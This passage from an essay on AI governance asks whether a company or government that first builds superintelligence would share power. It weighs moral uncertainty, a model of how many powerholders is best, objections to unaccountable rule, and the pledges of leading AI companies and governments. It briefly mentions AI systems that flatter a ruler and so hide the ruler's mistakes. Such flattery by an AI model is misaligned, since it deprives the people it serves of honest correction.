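People may not use their leverage in time. When the race is close, a leader can tell the staff that any delay would let somebody worse win. Each engineer may also expect that someone else would do the job if they refused, and a strike over who will control superintelligence can seem odd before the danger is obvious.

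What engineers or allies ask for matters as much as when they ask. If they accept a promise of future income, the frontrunner can stop paying when it no longer needs them. They would do better to ask for something that still constrains the frontrunner after they lose their leverage, such as board seats, outside auditors with full access, or physical control of some of the chips.

### A well-meaning frontrunner that refuses

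A frontrunner that wants power only to do good might refuse to share it because it trusts its own values more than its rivals'.

A frontrunner might refuse to share power with a country because that usually means sharing it with the country's government. If the government jails its critics, a share of advanced AI might help it jail more of them, perhaps permanently. A kind frontrunner could instead send medicine and money to the people there without giving their rulers a veto. Suppose the frontrunner values the whole future at 1 under its own control and at −1 under that government's control, because the government would use it for repression, and values shares in proportion. Giving the government a tenth of the future would then lower the total value from 1 to 0.8, while wasting that tenth would lower it only to 0.9.

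Anthropic's *2028* makes a political version of this case, arguing that whoever builds the most capable systems will shape the norms for using them, and that democratically elected governments should hold this responsibility. This claim to normative legitimacy is reasonable with respect to those governments' own citizens but weaker for everyone else. People in Nigeria or China cannot vote in American elections, so an American government that controlled their future would be no more answerable to them than the Chinese government would be to Americans.

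The frontrunner's trust in itself is also poor evidence that it is trustworthy. Its rival probably trusts itself too, and at least one of them is wrong. People who gain great power are not a random sample either, and Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* warns that many routes to concentrated power select for bad rulers. A frontrunner that reached superintelligence first should consider what sort of organisation tends to win such a race.

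### Sharing because of moral doubt

Doubt about its own values does not by itself give a frontrunner enough reason to share power. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that its values are right and a 40% chance that its rival's are. If value grows in proportion to resources, keeping everything yields 60% of the possible value on average and splitting equally yields 50%, so the frontrunner should keep everything.

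If value grows as the square root of resources, keeping everything is still worth 0.60, but an equal split is worth about 0.71. The best division gives the frontrunner's values about 69% of the resources and the rival's 31%, for a value of 0.72. Even then, the frontrunner could hedge morally without sharing power, by keeping control of all the resources and devoting 31% of them to the rival's values.

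Forethought gives one reason a frontrunner might doubt that it would be a good custodian of other people's values. A person who took power alone might be surrounded by yes-men who depended on them completely, and would have little chance of discovering a mistake. AI systems that flatter the ruler would make this worse. Equals with different views could challenge the ruler's judgment. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from increasing the number of powerholders from one to between 10 and 100.

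It also models the chance that at least one powerholder has the right values and acts on them. Forethought calls such a person a *bodhisattva*, after the Buddhist figure who works to free all beings from suffering. Most people in the model care little about distant galaxies, so those galaxies go to the bodhisattvas and to people with equally ambitious but incompatible aims. If there are B bodhisattvas and R of these competitors, the future achieves B/(B + R) of its possible value. A single *destroyer*, who is willing and able to ruin everything, reduces that value to zero.

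The table applies the model with one bodhisattva and one competitor in every 10,000 people.

| Number of powerholders | Average value without destroyers | Average value if one person in a million is a destroyer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 18% |

Based on several models like this, Forethought's best guess for the ideal number of powerholders is between 10,000 and a million, and probably more after accounting for other considerations, such as the unfairness of concentrated power. These numbers are very uncertain. Forethought's estimates of how common bodhisattvas are range from one person in four to one in a million, and if one in four is right, a committee of powerholders would be enough.

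The model also assumes that powerholders differ from each other as much as randomly chosen people do. Senior staff at one AI company, or ministers in one government, are much more alike. A frontrunner persuaded by this argument would therefore gain much more from sharing power with a large and varied public than with a handful of foreign officials. The argument won't persuade a frontrunner that is sure it is already the bodhisattva.

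### Sharing because unaccountable rule is wrong

Some people would object to a single ruler even if its values were perfect. The philosopher David Estlund points out that knowing better than others doesn't by itself give anyone authority over them, and he calls the assumption that it does the expert/boss fallacy. Philip Pettit and other republican philosophers add that people aren't free if someone can interfere in their lives at will, however kindly that person behaves, just as a slave with a gentle master isn't free.

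A frontrunner that believed it owed people a say, whether or not they could cause trouble, would not need to calculate how much their acceptance is worth. It would share power even if doing so made the future somewhat worse by its own standards, much as a democrat accepts losing an election to a party with worse policies.

It is harder to say whom the frontrunner should share power with. If unaccountable rule is wrong, sharing power with a second unaccountable government only partly helps. The citizens of both countries would gain some protection if each government could block the other's worst plans, but the two might also agree to suppress everyone else. The objection to unaccountable rule is therefore at least as strong a reason to give power to legislatures, courts and international bodies that ordinary people can influence as it is to make a deal between two leaders.

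A frontrunner could argue that there isn't time to get the world's consent. If a worse actor is about to take control of everything, waiting for consent could mean losing any chance of getting it. A temporary trusteeship might be justified then, but people who seize power in an emergency often justify keeping it by claiming the emergency isn't over. The argument would be more convincing if the frontrunner set an end date and gave somebody else the means to enforce it.

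### What the leading companies have offered

The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that Sam Altman told OpenAI employees in October 2026 about three proposals for developing superintelligence safely. According to Huxiu, they were an international regulator like the IAEA, a merger of the main AI companies, and one company so far ahead that it could stop all the others. Altman opposed the third and preferred the regulator, but said OpenAI couldn't give up its competitive position while it waited for everyone to agree.

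Letting a regulator inspect advanced models and impose safety limits would be a form of power-sharing. But if every company waits for the regulator before slowing down, the leader may get so far ahead that it no longer needs one.

OpenAI has made a more demanding promise in its charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI kept the charter when it restructured in 2025 and still published this clause in June 2026.

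The clause would give away real power, since OpenAI would stop pursuing its own lead and help the frontrunner. But it applies only when OpenAI is behind, so it doesn't commit OpenAI to share anything if it wins. OpenAI also decides whether the other project is careful enough. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected transformative AI by 2028, which is close to the two-year trigger. That doesn't prove the condition has been met, because Anthropic didn't give odds of building it itself. But if OpenAI thought the condition had been met, Altman's remarks in October would be hard to reconcile with the charter.

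*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, doesn't repeat the promise. It says that OpenAI will resist the concentration of power, and that key decisions about AI should come from democratic processes and not just from AI companies. Altman also expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and other AGI projects on safety. But the principles don't name a democratic process or say which decisions it would cover, so nobody could use them to overrule OpenAI.

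On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the idea is for AI companies to agree on the limits and require safeguards before each increase in capability. An agreed limit would restrain the leading company, and so could shift some power to the others. How much would depend on who could check compliance and stop a company that exceeded the limit.

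Anthropic's *2028* offers less to rivals. It calls for the United States and its allies to hold a lead of 12 to 24 months, partly so that democracies can get "favorable terms" with authoritarian states. Allies would get American AI and perhaps a voice in setting global norms. China would get dialogue on AI safety, which Anthropic supports and thinks would be most productive when the American lead is large. A large lead gives China more reason to listen, but Stafford and Trager's model shows that it can also remove the leader's reason to offer anything.

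Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government in September to help companies cooperate on safety, and OpenAI revealed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the companies' worries about antitrust law made many people suspect other motives. Companies that share power with each other don't necessarily earn anyone else's acceptance, because a safety pact among the three leading companies looks a lot like a cartel to outsiders.

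### The Windfall Clause and the Manchester Compact

The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, is a contract in which a company promises to give away part of its profits if they become enormous. Suppose a company promised half of any profit above 1% of world output. If world output were $120 trillion and the company made $3.2 trillion in profit, it would give away $1 trillion but keep full control of its AI. The clause therefore mostly shares benefits, although payments that large could transfer some power too. It binds only companies that sign it, and a company strong enough to ignore courts could break it.

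Britain's proposed Manchester Compact would give others a little power but no money. In Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham sets out four guardrails for governments to agree on when Britain leads the G20 in 2027:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
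- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Independent checks would limit a frontrunner's freedom to hide what it is doing. However, the proposal doesn't say that the experts could stop a company from training a model, or what would happen if a government ignored them. Without the power to act on the dangers they find, the experts could influence a frontrunner but not control it.

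Britain is also asking others for this, because the leading companies are mostly American. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the support of both the United States and China. Burnham's statement that "elected governments" must shape AI's future may not help persuade Beijing.

### Whether benefits can buy acceptance

A frontrunner might hope to win people over with free AI and cash payments while keeping all the control. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Clare, Manning and Dennis) gives some reasons to think this would work better in some countries than in others.

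Clare and colleagues distinguish sharing money, access to AI systems, and the resources for building them, such as chips and expertise. Money or access might satisfy a poor country that mainly wants growth and better hospitals, but probably not a country that wants to make its own decisions about AI. Clare and colleagues note that a share of the profits may do nothing to satisfy that country's wish to take part in developing the technology, and that some gifts would make it dependent on the giver. Sharing chips and expertise would serve that wish better, but it would also spread dangerous capabilities and come much closer to sharing power.

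Benefits also win less acceptance if people would have got them anyway. Clare and colleagues point out that people in more than 150 countries have already downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times, and that access to advanced models is rapidly getting cheaper.

Dependence can easily look like acceptance. If a country's hospitals run on the frontrunner's AI, its government will be polite and its citizens may be grateful, but the frontrunner can't tell from this whether they think it has any right to rule. It would find out what they think if the country got another supplier. A frontrunner that will always be the only supplier may not care, and a selfish one would have no need to. A frontrunner that wanted to be entitled to its power would have to give the country some way to refuse it.
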